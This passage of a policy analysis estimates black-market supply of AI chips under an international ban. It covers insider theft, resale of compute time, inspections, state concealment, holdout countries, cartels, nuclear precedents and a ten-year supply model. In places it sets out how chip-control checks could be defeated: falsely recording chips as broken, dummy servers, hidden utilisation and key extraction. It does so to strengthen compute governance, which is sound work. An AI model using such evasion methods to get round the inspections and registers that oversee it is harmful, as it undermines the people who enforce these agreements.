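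Employers would take more care if they were held responsible for losses. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a paper trail that makes the last recorded holder responsible for a missing chip. This would give every company that handles the chip a reason to check what it receives. It would also give a company that discovers a theft a reason to hide it, unless reporting the theft promptly greatly reduced the penalty.

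### Selling time on a registered machine

An insider can also sell a chip's computing time without moving the chip. A data-centre manager might run a secret customer's work under a lawful customer's name, or on machines that the logs list as idle. Inspectors who counted the chips would find none missing.

Checking for insider diversion means accounting for computation as well as hardware. Avellar and Grunewald describe audits that compare a cloud company's allocation logs, bills and usage data. The computation a customer has received equals the number of chips multiplied by each chip's peak speed, the seconds they ran and their utilisation (the share of peak speed they reached).

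A site that runs 10,000 H100s all year at 40% utilisation performs about 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. If the manager reports 38%, the hidden 5% of the work comes to about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, six times MIRI's limit for a training run. The secret customer would reach that limit in about two months. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using a standard assumption about utilisation where nobody can measure it, but auditors who relied on one could easily miss a gap of two percentage points. The cloud company also compiles the data itself, which is a weakness if the manager is the seller.

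Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest a stricter form of this accounting. The site declares what its chips did, inspectors rerun a sample of the declared work to check it, and the site must show that the unexplained hours are too few for a forbidden project. The inspectors would need a data centre that both sides trusted with their secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

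As an independent check, the appendix to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes comparing a site's metered power draw with the draw expected from its declared chips. If inspectors also knew how busy the chips were supposed to be, they could detect secret work on machines listed as idle. The comparison would reveal little if secret work replaced lawful work, because the chips would draw about the same power either way.

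These methods suit large projects better than small ones. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider uses of thousands of chips over several months. A manager who sold time on 50 chips would be well below that scale. They also expect that devices that monitor chips from outside, such as power sensors and taps on network cables, could still be circumvented until engineers have done much more work on them.

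Slower cables between chips would limit what the customer could do with the computing time, because training a large model requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished one does. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow links to everything else. With this setup, a dishonest manager could still sell time for running existing models but would have trouble selling a large training run. Unlike someone with a stolen chip, the customer would also lose access as soon as the manager was caught or transferred.

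### Random checks

Counting every chip at every visit would be slow, so inspectors would pick a sample of serial numbers from the register and ask to see those chips. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) recommends short notice and random timing for inspections, to make cover-ups harder. With a day's warning, a site could borrow chips from another building.

If a share *f* of the registered chips is missing and inspectors pick *n* at random, their chance of finding at least one gap is about

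1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If a fraction *f* of a site's chips is missing, each chip that inspectors pick has a probability of 1 − *f* of being present. The probability that all *n* chips in their sample are present, and that they therefore find nothing, is (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Suppose 100 chips are missing from a site with 100,000, so that *f* is 0.1%. A sample of 1,000 gives a 63% chance of finding at least one missing chip, and a sample of 3,000 gives 95%.

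The size of the site hardly affects the chance of detection as long as the sample is a small share of the site's chips. Inspectors could draw 3,000 serial numbers from a worldwide register and have the same 95% chance of finding a missing chip if 0.1% of all chips were missing. This is the main strength of random checks against large thefts. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* argues that random audits would probably be enough to find evidence of diversion, because a leading training run needs so many chips.

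Small thefts are harder to find. If only 10 of the 100,000 chips are missing, a sample of 3,000 has a 26% chance of including one of them. Inspectors would have to check about 30,000 to get back to 95%. Repeated thefts would become easier to detect if the missing chips stayed on the register, but a careful thief would record each one as broken, transferred or destroyed before taking the next. The false entry removes the chip from the group that inspectors sample, so no number of random checks on the remaining chips would reveal the theft.

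Thieves can also replace stolen chips with dummies. The alleged scheme in the Supermicro case included non-working copies of servers with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. The formula assumes that inspectors notice every missing chip in their sample. If they recognise only one dummy in ten, 100 missing chips are as hard to find as 10, and the chance of detecting the theft with a sample of 3,000 falls from 95% to 26%. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to confirm that equipment works. A stronger test would be to switch on a chip and have it prove its identity with a secret cryptographic key stored inside it, which is much harder to copy than a sticker.

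They also suggest asking owners to send in randomly chosen chips within 24 to 48 hours. An owner whose chip is already abroad would struggle to meet the deadline, and a laboratory can examine a chip more closely than an inspector in a server room. Under a ban, however, every request would put a valuable working chip in transit, where it is easier to steal. Inspectors could avoid this by testing the chosen chips on site.

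### The theft at Luch

Nuclear plants have long had to account for material that their own staff could steal. In 1992 Leonid Smirnov, an engineer at the Luch plant in Podolsk, south of Moscow, stole about 1.5 kg of highly enriched uranium, which can be used in nuclear weapons. Potter and Sokova (2002) call it the first case of nuclear trafficking in the former Soviet Union that was significant for weapons proliferation.

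Smirnov explained his method in a 1996 interview with the American documentary programme Frontline. He weighed the uranium and kept the accounts himself. Some material always went missing in processing, so the plant allowed for "irretrievable losses" of about 3%. He lost less than the allowance by working neatly, and he kept about 1% a month for himself. He filled small glass vials while his colleagues were out smoking and carried them home in his bag through exits that had no radiation detectors.

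The thefts went on for about three and a half months, and Camp's *Lessons from a Real-Life Insider* puts their number at 25 to 30. Nobody at the plant noticed them. Police arrested Smirnov by chance at a railway station, where he had met neighbours they suspected of stealing batteries. He had hoped to earn about $500, enough for a new refrigerator and stove.

Camp, an analyst at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, thinks a rule against working alone, checks at the exits and a stronger security culture would have helped detect the thefts or even prevented them. She also criticises the 3% allowance as unusually high. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) recommends setting such limits by the amount of material needed for a weapon. With a percentage limit, the loss of a dangerous amount can go unnoticed if the plant handles enough uranium.

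Chips are easier to account for than uranium powder in one respect, because they are separate objects with serial numbers. Powder settles in pipes and ducts, so a plant's books never balance exactly. For chips, the authority can set the permitted loss at zero and require owners to hand over the remains of every failed chip. MIRI's rule has this effect, since it counts a broken chip as a working one until officials certify its destruction. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also compares nuclear accounting with a register that tracks chips from the factory to their destruction.

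A laxer rule would let chip thieves copy Smirnov. Suppose the authority accepted written reports of failure and investigated only if a site lost more than 2% of its chips in a year. A site with 100,000 chips could report 2,000 failures. If its true failure rate matched Delta's 0.45%, only 450 of those failures would be real, and staff could steal the other 1,550 chips without exceeding the limit.

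The number of chips would make them harder to monitor. If every registered H100e were an actual H100 in a server of eight, there would be about 2.4 million servers. Scher and colleagues quote the IAEA as having more than 23,000 seals and 1,400 cameras in use, so putting one seal on each server would take about 100 times as many seals as the IAEA uses. Moving chips into fewer sites would reduce the work, because inspectors could seal a storeroom or watch a single exit.

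Chips also give off no radiation, so a radiation detector at the door cannot find them. Guards would have to search bags, and metal detectors would also react to tools and laptops. Scher and Thiergart expect lost or stolen chips to be hard to find because they look much like other computer parts from a distance. A stolen chip is useful by itself, whereas Smirnov pointed out that his uranium was not enough for a bomb. Someone who stole one H100 a week would have 16 in four months, which is MIRI's limit for an undeclared cluster.

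### Seals, signals and informants

Seals and cameras work best on chips that nobody needs to touch. A broken seal on a crate in storage is clear evidence of tampering. In a working data centre, technicians open servers all the time, so inspectors would have to compare each opening with the repair log. Seals and cameras don't stop a thief, and they depend on somebody following up quickly.

Location checks would cover chips in use. A check measures how long a chip takes to respond to a message from a server at a known place. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a quick response shows that the chip is near the server. In recent smuggling cases, according to *5G CATS* (2026), investigators had to reconstruct the route from shipping and payment records months or years later. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost less than $1 million to develop and the server network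 $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, which is very little compared with the chips' value.

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) notes that authorities would be alerted if many chips stopped responding at once. A single unresponsive chip could be faulty, so a thief who took chips one at a time would not stand out. Inspectors would have to ask for the remains each time, so catching such a thief depends on the rule on broken chips. A skilled thief might also extract the chip's secret key and use it in another computer, which would keep responding from the original site. Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips could resist a capable government's attempt to do this. Private thieves would find it harder to extract the key.

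Offline licensing would be a stronger deterrent because it would make stolen chips useless. Under this system, a chip works only while it has a valid licence, which the authority renews from time to time. A stolen chip would stop working when its licence ran out, so buyers would pay much less for it. The officials who issue licences would become a new target for bribery, but there would be fewer of them to watch than data-centre technicians.

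Existing chips were not built for this. Scher and Thiergart estimate that secure new chips would take at least two years to develop, and a production ban would rule them out. The authority would therefore have to fit existing chips with an extra security processor in a tamper-proof case. Scher and Thiergart expect one version of this retrofit to take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and install. The security processors could be much simpler than AI chips, but the ban would have to let somebody make them.

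Informants are the main defence against thefts that leave no trace in the records. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how well whistleblower schemes work, because that depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they remain. Smirnov had no accomplices and told nobody, not even his family. He would have been easier to catch when he tried to sell, since he planned to walk around Moscow dropping hints at company offices. Rewards might therefore work better on brokers and buyers than on the thief's colleagues. They would also need safeguards, because an insider could steal a chip and have a friend claim the reward for finding it.

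### Destroying chips or keeping them in use

Destroying a chip ends the risk of theft, which otherwise continues for as long as the chip is in monitored use. Scher and colleagues prefer monitored use, but they were weighing the best way to prevent superintelligence. For limiting black-market supply alone, destruction looks better, provided that few chips go missing on the way to the shredder.

Destroying all 19.5 million registered H100e would, within a short time, send them through the stages where custody is weakest. If 0.5% disappeared, the black market would gain about 98,000, as many as from five years of thefts at 0.1% a year. Even at 50,000 a day, the work would take 13 months, and the last chips in the queue would spend most of that time in storage. Crews could reduce the risk by breaking the processors and memory inside the data centres before anyone moved them.

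A ban would also give staff more reason to steal. Smirnov worked for decades without stealing anything, then turned to theft when inflation destroyed the value of his pay. Camp concludes that national economic events can turn loyal employees into thieves. A government that dismantled the AI industry would rely on people who expected to lose their jobs to guard chips worth several years' wages. Keeping them on full pay until the last chip was gone would cost little compared with Krueger's buyback.

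Switching chips off without destroying them is a compromise. MIRI's agreement requires it wherever inspectors cannot be sure what the chips are doing, and inspectors would keep checking that they stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten regard a complete shutdown as a reliable last resort, because an operator can cut the power to a whole site from one place. A shutdown would stop insiders from selling computing time, but the chips would be just as valuable to a thief, and location checks would no longer work on them.

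## What states could buy, hide or protect

On its own territory, a government employs most of the customs officers, police and register keepers whom a private smuggler or data-centre thief would have to evade or deceive. It can let a crate through the port unopened, declare a building a military secret and jail anyone who talks about it. It can also take chips from their owners by law, so a high black-market price may not deter it.

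### How state power helps

A member state that wants to hide chips has its best chance before it signs. Chips it moves to a military site before then never enter the register. The main obstacle is the manufacturer's sales records. Nvidia's are in the United States, so China would find it safer to hide Huawei chips, because Huawei's records are within its reach. Outside estimates of Huawei's 2025 output already differ by about 600,000 chips. After signing, the government would have to remove chips that foreign inspectors had counted. It could falsely report that the chips had broken down, but the inspectors would ask for the broken chips.

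Buying AI chips would still be legal in a state that did not join the ban, so banks could handle the payment, courts could enforce the contract and dealers could advertise. China is already in this position under American export controls. A universal ban is meant to remove both lawful buyers and production, and a holdout would bring back lawful buyers. It would bring back production only if it had its own fab. Otherwise it could use only the chips it already had and any diverted from member states.

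A holdout could also shelter chips that belong to others. An owner who shipped servers there before the ban could rent out time on them to customers anywhere. Only data would cross the border, so customs officers in the member states would have no chips to seize.

Any state with chips could supply other buyers, whether or not it had joined the ban. It could send chips by military aircraft or in diplomatic bags, which foreign officials are not allowed to open. It could also let an ally use a secret data centre.

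A state that keeps its hidden chips for itself breaks the ban but does not supply the black market. It may shrink that market, because dealers cannot sell the chips it has taken. It also has a reason not to sell, since any buyer could inform on it. The chips could still reach the black market later. A secret site is on no international register, so a technician who steals from it has to deceive only his employer. If the government fell, the guards might also start selling chips.

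| What the state does | How state power helps | What limits the supply | Effect on the black market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hides chips as a member | Secrecy law and control of domestic records | Foreign sales records, inspectors and spies | None while it keeps the chips |
| Buys chips as a holdout | The purchase is lawful, and banks and customs cooperate | The number of chips that people can divert elsewhere | Raises demand and prices |
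| Shelters other owners as a holdout | Police leave the owners alone | The chips already in the country | Adds rented computing |
| Supplies others | Military transport and official cover | The state's own stock, unless it has a fab | Adds supply directly |

### How many chips China could hide

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* has the United States and China make a deal in 2029, and a supplement to the scenario estimates how many chips China could hide. According to the main estimate, as quoted by a reader in July 2026, if the Chinese government began competently diverting chips a year before the deal, it could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4% of the world's AI computing capacity without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The modellers put an 80% chance on the true figure falling within this range. They also assume that the American government carries out the plan's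 policies competently.

A lot of suspicion could still fall short of "unambiguous." American officials took about two years to blacklist Megaspeed, which was only a company. A government under suspicion could refuse to answer questions, and the other side would have to decide whether to risk the whole deal over incomplete evidence.

The same reader gave the median as 1.5 million H100e. This fits the interval, because one of the plan's authors put the world stock at about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029, and 1.5 million is 0.75% of that. The world stock would then be ten times its size at the end of 2025, so it would have to slightly more than double each year. An earlier deal would leave fewer chips to hide, so the next table applies the same shares to smaller stocks, although the share China could hide might also change over time.

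| Share hidden | End of 2025 (20 million H100e) | End of 2026 (40–60 million) | Start of 2029 (200 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 20,000 | 40,000–60,000 | 200,000 |
| 0.75% | 150,000 | 300,000–450,000 | 1.5 million |
| 1.4% | 280,000 | 560,000–840,000 | 2.8 million |

These are large amounts for one country to hide. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to about 2.8 million H100e of computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Based on the 2025 stock, the upper end of the AI Futures Project's range would be a tenth of that total. It would be a larger share of the chips in China, because ChinaTalk's total includes capacity that Chinese firms rent abroad.

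Smuggled chips would give the government a head start. Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100e is about 3% of the world's stock, more than twice the upper end of the AI Futures Project's interval. The two figures are compatible because the United States already has evidence that many of the smuggled chips exist, although it may not know where they are. By 2029, the same 660,000 H100e would be only 0.33% of the projected stock. If the chips still worked and the government could collect them from their owners, it would still have more than the roughly 500,000 H100e that a secret project has in one branch of the scenario.

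One of the plan's authors says the median of 1.5 million does not yet account for the chance that somebody discovers the chips. In the scenario, both governments are very confident by 2040 that no secret project survives, because they have reliable lie detectors and can audit AI systems without exposing private data. The author thought a project with about 500,000 H100e would very likely be discovered even without these tools, but was less sure of this and gave no percentage. Nobody has a reliable lie detector yet, so this less certain judgement is more relevant to a ban that begins soon.

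Scott Alexander uses a slightly higher figure for hidden chips, 1.5%, in Astral Codex Ten. He reports the AI Futures Project's calculation that a country using them for military AI would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, because it would have so little computing power compared with everyone else. In the 500,000 H100e branch, the rest of the world has about 400 times as much, and roughly half the world's total goes to AI research. A secret project could still learn new methods from published research, so the plan restricts improvements in algorithms and lets the lawful stock of chips grow.

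All these numbers are provisional. Larsen (2026) says in *Plan A*, a list of open research questions, that team members had different intuitions about covert projects while writing the scenario and that substantial uncertainty remains. According to the Japanese website Timewell, the team was still revising its supplements in late September, so the figures readers quoted in July may have changed.

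### Whether a state would try

A ban might give states more reason to hide chips. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, a reader asked why the two governments should not destroy the chip factories, the lithography machines and many of the existing chips. One of the plan's authors replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but would make hidden chips more dangerous. Under Plan A, a secret project with 100,000 GPUs would have a tiny share of a growing total, but in a world that had given up AI chips, it might have most of the AI computing power.

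The author imagined such a project in 2040. The economy has recovered from the loss of the chip industry, and talks on restarting AI development continue without agreement. The secret project has made its algorithms ten to a hundred times more efficient since 2030 and is a few years from fully automating AI research.

The reader argued that governments willing to destroy their own lithography machines would be afraid of AI, so neither the United States nor China would want a secret project. No other country seemed able to hide 100,000 GPUs. The reader put the chance that spies would discover a project at more than 70%, and expected the other powers to bomb it if they did. The chips would also break after about five years, with no replacements available.

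The argument that chips would wear out is the weakest of these. At a 9% annual failure rate, the high estimate from Meta's record, about 62,000 of 100,000 chips would still work after five years and 35,000 after eleven. At 2%, 80,000 would still work after eleven years. Aging would raise the failure rate, and heavy use might too. But even at 9%, a tenfold gain in efficiency would more than make up for the lost chips.

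A 70% chance of discovery would deter many governments, but it is less reassuring if more than one of them tries. If the United States and China both ran secret projects, and spies had an independent 70% chance of exposing each, the chance that at least one went undetected would be about 50%. One secret project might also lead to another, because a government that believed its rival was hiding chips would have a stronger reason to hide some itself.

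Another commenter thought the reader had the incentives wrong. Each power can gain an advantage by secretly building an AI somewhat stronger than the treaty allows. If both are more afraid of AI, they will agree on a lower limit, but each can still gain by exceeding it. The reader replied that countries sometimes keep their word even when they would gain by cheating. The commenter accepted that as a separate reason to comply, based on honour rather than fear.

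This rejoinder is sound for AI systems that a government thinks it can control, but not for one it expects to kill its own citizens along with everyone else's. The dispute therefore depends on what leaders believe, though they need not be very frightened to agree to a treaty. As a third commenter noted, a government needs much less conviction to accept a limit that binds its rival than to leave a powerful AI unused when the rival could be secretly running one.

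Hiding chips is also a smaller step than using them. A government could store 50,000 in a bunker in case the treaty collapsed, with no plan to train anything. Stored chips would draw no power and need few staff, so spies would have less to find than if the chips were running. This is probably the most likely way for states to cheat. The chips would not reach the black market unless the government sold them or lost control of them.

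### Countries that stay outside

Even a country with no AI industry could be a useful shelter for chip dealers. Alexander doubts that other countries are very important, because none of them can do much with AI on its own, and that may be right about superintelligence. In Plan A, these countries accept the rules in exchange for shared benefits, such as data centres on their territory.

MIRI takes holdouts more seriously in a post about countries that do not join its agreement. Monitoring them would be costly, which could discourage small states from joining while few members share the cost. Holdouts could also attract researchers from member states and give companies a place to do forbidden work. Companies there could undercut competitors that have to pay for compliance, giving those competitors a reason to lobby against membership.

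MIRI proposes starting with incentives for countries to join. Members could use the coalition's supervised computing clusters for beneficial purposes, and richer members would help poorer ones with technical support and costs. Countries that stayed out would face bans on their AI services and restrictions on raw materials for the AI supply chain. Most countries with many advanced chips depend heavily on trade with the United States, China or both, so MIRI expects economic pressure to bring them in.

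The coalition would also deny holdouts new chips, chipmaking equipment and computing time. If China, the United States and their close allies all joined, MIRI thinks other countries would find it virtually impossible to make state-of-the-art AI hardware. Members would check how their own registered chips were used, so that holdouts could not rent them. Any chips that holdouts already had would gradually wear out. People and companies from member states would have a duty not to fund, equip or teach banned research anywhere in the world.

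Denying supply works well against a holdout that wants new hardware in bulk, because so few firms can make it, but less well against one that buys existing chips from thieves and smugglers. MIRI's agreement leaves millions of chips with private owners in member states, and a foreign government could pay more for them than most criminals. Denial therefore depends on how well members track and guard their own chips. Insiders would have to steal about 0.05% of the registered stock each year to supply a holdout with 10,000 H100e a year.

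If pressure failed, the coalition would move from sanctions to cyberattacks and then to seizing, disabling or destroying hardware. In its earlier post on covert projects, MIRI imagines members warning a country that refuses monitoring that they will do "almost anything in our power" to stop it, even at the risk of military retaliation. A state that left the agreement would have 12 months to help neutralise its clusters, and could still be attacked if it raced for superintelligence.

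Such a threat is more believable against a large data centre than against a small black-market dealer. No government is likely to start a war over two servers, so a holdout state that sheltered many small owners could stay below the level at which others would use force. After an attack on a large site, the holdout's government could still seize surviving chips from private companies. But under a universal ban it could not buy replacements, so the attack would set it back further than it would today.

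MIRI cites North Korea and Iran as examples of what happens to countries that defy the rules on nuclear weapons. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and came under severe sanctions, while other countries repeatedly sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme. Both countries suffered for their defiance, but they are poor evidence that pressure works. North Korea built the weapons despite the sanctions, and attacking it is now much more dangerous as a result.

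### Drug cartels as buyers

The reader who raised the cartels under MIRI's post on covert projects also suggested that a cartel might see superintelligence as a way to gain a decisive advantage over governments if everyone else stopped pursuing it. The reader expected a surprising number of AI researchers to be willing to work for one. Because cartels are hard to defeat, the reader's only proposed remedy was to recognise them as something like states and persuade them to join the agreement, which the reader called "a really big ask".

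Aaron Scher called this a non-trivial problem and cartels an interesting test case. He compared the problem to keeping weapons of mass destruction from criminals and terrorists. He expected a legal market for GPUs to continue, and member states would crack down on chip smuggling. Few people know how to develop leading AI systems, and he thought social pressure would keep most of them away from cartels. Governments could also intervene, much as they do against terrorist recruitment. MIRI's post puts the technical staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000, with perhaps a few hundred critical to progress.

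Scher's answer is convincing about superintelligence but less relevant to supply, because a cartel does not need famous researchers to buy chips, run existing models for fraud or sell computing time. Price would be a bigger obstacle. If chips became ten times as expensive, 10,000 H100s would cost about $3 billion. They would also need 15 megawatts of power, steady cooling and a building that stays safe from bombing and raids for years. A cartel can bribe local police, but it cannot protect the building with secrecy laws, air defences or diplomatic complaints.

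A few hundred chips would be much easier. They would cost tens of millions of dollars and fit into an ordinary industrial building. Cartels also have smuggling routes and corrupt contacts in several countries, so they might do better smuggling chips for other buyers. A government outside the ban that wanted chips from member states would be an obvious customer, and working with it would give the cartel the state protection it lacks.

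### The Khan network

The nuclear black market run by Abdul Qadeer Khan tests both arguments, because it involved a holdout that supplied others and treaty members that cheated. The holdout was Pakistan, which never joined the NPT. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands in the early 1970s for a subcontractor of Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium in centrifuges. He returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 with centrifuge designs and the names of suppliers, and led the enrichment programme that gave the country material for nuclear weapons.

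From about 1987, Khan and his partners sold the same technology abroad. Their customers included Iran and Libya, both members of the treaty, and North Korea, a member until it announced its withdrawal in 2003.

| Customer | Period | What the network supplied | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | 1987 to the mid-1990s | Drawings for two types of centrifuge and parts for about 500 machines of the older type | An opposition group revealed the enrichment site at Natanz in 2002, and the programme continued |
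| North Korea | 1990s to the early 2000s | About two dozen centrifuges, according to Pakistan's then president, Pervez Musharraf | It showed American visitors an enrichment plant in 2010 |
| Libya | 1997 to 2003 | 20 complete centrifuges, parts for 200 more, uranium gas and a weapon design; Libya also ordered 10,000 newer machines | It gave up the programme before it had a working plant |

Khan's network lasted about 16 years. It had partners in Europe, South Africa, Turkey and Dubai, and a factory in Malaysia made centrifuge parts for the Libyan order. American intelligence had penetrated the network several years before it collapsed. In October 2003 the authorities diverted a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, to Italy and found centrifuge parts on their way from Dubai to Libya. Libya was already in secret talks with Britain and the United States, and in December it renounced its programme.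 Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004.

Musharraf pardoned him the next day. Khan spent five years under house arrest, and Pakistan did not let foreign investigators question him. How much the government knew about his sales remains in dispute. A private smuggler would not have had the government's protection, though most of Khan's associates who were tried abroad received light sentences.

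The case gives some support to the view that spies would discover secret projects, since they discovered this one. But action was slow, because the agencies watched the network for years to learn more about it, and because Washington wanted to stay on good terms with Pakistan, whose help it needed in the 1980s against the Soviet army in Afghanistan, and again after September 2001. Governments might be equally slow to punish an ally that hid AI chips, although they would presumably act faster if they believed human survival was at stake.

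The record is mixed for MIRI's argument about holdouts. The network's customers were under growing pressure, and Libya abandoned its programme partly for that reason. But sanctions did not stop Pakistan from building weapons, and NPT membership did not stop Iran, Libya or North Korea from buying. Joining a chip ban would not prove that a state was complying with it either.

Authorities also had more time to intervene when the goods were centrifuges. Libya still had parts in crates after six years of purchases, because an enrichment plant needs thousands of centrifuges running together and engineers who can keep them running. Chips are finished products, so a buyer with electricity, cooling and a few competent technicians could put a shipment of servers to work within weeks. A seizure in the sixth year would come too late.

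Khan's partners could have new parts made to order, and much of the work needed only precision machine tools. After a universal ban, a chip network could not have new chips made. If a government had hidden 150,000 H100e and sold 10,000 a year, it would run out after 15 years, about as long as Khan's network lasted. A holdout with a working fab could keep making chips to sell. China already makes several hundred thousand AI chips a year, so whether it joined the ban would affect the supply of chips more than whether all the smaller holdouts did.

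## A worked estimate of supply over ten years

The supply of unregistered chips over time follows from a simple calculation, repeated once for each year:

unregistered chips next year = this year's × (1 − attrition − seizures) + new diversion

Nobody has measured any of the inputs directly. Attrition comes closest, because it starts from a count of faults at Meta.

| Input | Value | Status | Basis |
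|---|---|---|---|
| Unregistered chips at the start | 200,000 H100e | Assumed | 1% of the stock at the end of 2025, within Aaron Scher's guess of 10,000 to 500,000 |
| Registered chips at the start | 19.8 million H100e | Estimated | Epoch's sales data, minus the 200,000 |
| Attrition | 9% a year | Estimated | The high reading of Meta's fault count |
| Seizures | 0 or 10% a year | Assumed | No precedent |
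| Theft and other leaks from registered sites | 10,000 H100e in the first year | Assumed | About 0.05% of registered chips |
| New chips, if production continues | 1.8 or 13 million H100e a year | Estimated | Enough to replace failures, or the growth of the stock in 2025 |
| New chips lost before registration | 0.4% | Assumed | About a tenth of the share smuggled in 2025 |

The starting figure of 200,000 is lower than the figure of about 500,000 in the middle case above, which assumed China would fail to trace half of its smuggled chips. The stock has also grown since 2025. If a ban began with two or three times as many chips in every category, all the results below would double or triple.

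### Attrition, seizures and leaks

With no seizures and no new diversion, a stock of 200,000 chips falls to about 125,000 after five years and 78,000 after ten. If police also seize 10% of the remaining chips each year, 24,000 are left after ten years.

A 10% seizure rate would be hard to achieve. In the first year, police would have to find 20,000 chips, or 2,500 eight-chip servers. Epoch AI assumes that investigators detect about 25% of smuggling, but that doesn't make 10% a cautious estimate of seizures, because the chips may be anywhere by the time investigators detect a deal.

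Now suppose there are no seizures, but insiders divert 10,000 chips a year from registered sites. The unregistered stock then falls towards about 110,000 and levels off, because 9% of the chips break each year, and 9% of 110,000 is roughly the 10,000 that insiders add.

A leak could stay that large only if the stock of registered chips did too. After a production ban, registered chips would also wear out, and at 9% a year only 7.7 million of the 19.8 million would be left after ten years. If insiders kept stealing the same share, the number they stole each year would fall from 10,000 to about 4,300 by the tenth year. The black market would then keep shrinking, though slowly, with no permanent minimum size.

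| Seizures | Leak from registered sites | After 5 years (H100e) | After 10 years (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 125,000 | 78,000 |
| 10% a year | None | 70,000 | 24,000 |
| None | 10,000 every year | 167,000 | 146,000 |
| None | 10,000, shrinking with the registered stock | 159,000 | 121,000 |
| 10% a year | 10,000, shrinking with the registered stock | 97,000 | 51,000 |

### Three policies compared

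The last row of that table shows the result for a production ban. Estimates for the other policies can use the same starting stock, attrition and seizures.

Monitored production would also leak, because some new chips would disappear before anyone registered them. Epoch estimates that 480,000 H100e were smuggled into China in 2025, about 3.7% of the roughly 13 million added to the world's stock that year. The calculation assumes that tracking would stop about nine-tenths of this, so 0.4% of new chips would still escape. Under a strict cap, fabs would make only the 1.8 million chips a year needed to replace failures. A looser regime might let them continue at the 2025 rate of 13 million, which would still be a sharp slowdown from the recent trend. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*, puts growth at 3.3 times a year since 2022, which would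 add 46 million H100e to a stock of 20 million in the first year.

The calculation assumes that crews finish destroying existing chips within a year. It also assumes that 0.5% of the registered chips go missing on the way to the shredder in the careless version, and 0.05% in the careful version.

The last column of the next table adds up the number of unregistered chips at the start of each of the ten years, giving a total in chip-years. One chip-year is one H100e available for a year. This total measures supply better than the number of chips left at the end, because a chip that police seize in year eight has already been used for seven years.

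| Policy, with 10% seizures a year | After 5 years (H100e) | After 10 years (H100e) | Chip-years over 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored production, 13 million new chips a year | 325,000 | 433,000 | 3.1 million |
| Monitored production, replacements only | 129,000 | 104,000 | 1.4 million |
| Production ban | 97,000 | 51,000 | 1.1 million |
| Production ban with careless destruction | 112,000 | 39,000 | 1.4 million |
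| Production ban with careful destruction | 74,000 | 26,000 | 1.0 million |

A production ban leaves about half as many chips after ten years as monitored production under the strict cap, and about an eighth as many as monitored production at the 2025 rate. The size of the ban's advantage over the strict cap depends on how well new chips are tracked. If 3.7% of new chips went missing, as in 2025, even replacement-only production would leave about 380,000 unregistered chips after ten years.

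Destruction is less clearly an improvement, because its one-off losses can outweigh the thefts it prevents. In the careless version, the black market has more chips than under a simple production ban until the seventh year, and more chip-years over the decade. Destruction reduces total supply over ten years only if fewer than about one chip in 400 goes missing.

A destruction requirement might also lead owners to hide more chips at the start, since they could no longer use them lawfully. If they hid 400,000 instead of 200,000, careful destruction would leave about 50,000 after ten years, almost the same number as under a production ban without destruction. Total supply over the decade would be much higher, at 1.9 million chip-years.

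These counts leave out how useful the hidden chips would be compared with lawful ones. According to IFP, a technology policy think tank, older generations of AI chips have stayed in use for training leading models for roughly four years. A hidden H100 would soon fall far behind lawful chips if fabs kept improving them, but not under a production ban.

### Which input matters most

The next table changes one input at a time for the production ban, which leaves 51,000 H100e after ten years with the original inputs.

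| Input | Range tried | H100e left after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| First-year leak from registered sites | 0.01% to 1% of registered chips | 30,000 to 520,000 |
| Unregistered chips at the start | 134,000 to 1.05 million | 43,000 to 154,000 |
| Attrition | 20% to 2% a year | 14,000 to 110,000 |
| Seizures | 20% to none a year | 24,000 to 121,000 |

The leak from registered sites affects the estimate most, mainly because nobody has even a rough idea how large it would be. A leak of 1%, the top of the range, is hard to believe. It would mean almost 200,000 stolen chips in the first year, and inspectors checking a few thousand random serial numbers would almost certainly notice unless the thieves had falsified the register or left convincing dummies. With a leak of 0.1%, the estimate is only 77,000 chips. If inspections keep the leak below 0.1%, the number of chips hidden at the start matters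 most.

The months before a ban are therefore unusually important. For every 100,000 additional chips that governments register in that time, the black market would have 100,000 fewer chips on the first day of the ban and about 12,000 fewer ten years later. Police could eventually achieve the same reduction by seizing more chips, but those chips would be in use until then.

### How many chips would be for sale

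All these totals include every chip outside the register, even those whose holders do not want to sell. A government hiding chips for a future project would keep them, as would a company secretly using them. Hoarders might wait for a higher price.

In the production-ban case, about 97,000 H100e are left after five years. If a tenth of them come up for sale during the next year, a buyer who wants one eight-chip server has nearly 10,000 H100e to choose from and needs only one willing seller.

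A buyer who wants thousands of chips for training would have a harder time, because the hidden chips would be a mix of older and newer models. Slow chips hold up fast ones during training, and every server needs compatible networking. Epoch assumes that about 83% of the chips smuggled into China in 2024 were of the H100's generation, but that the newer B200s and B300s made up about half in 2025.

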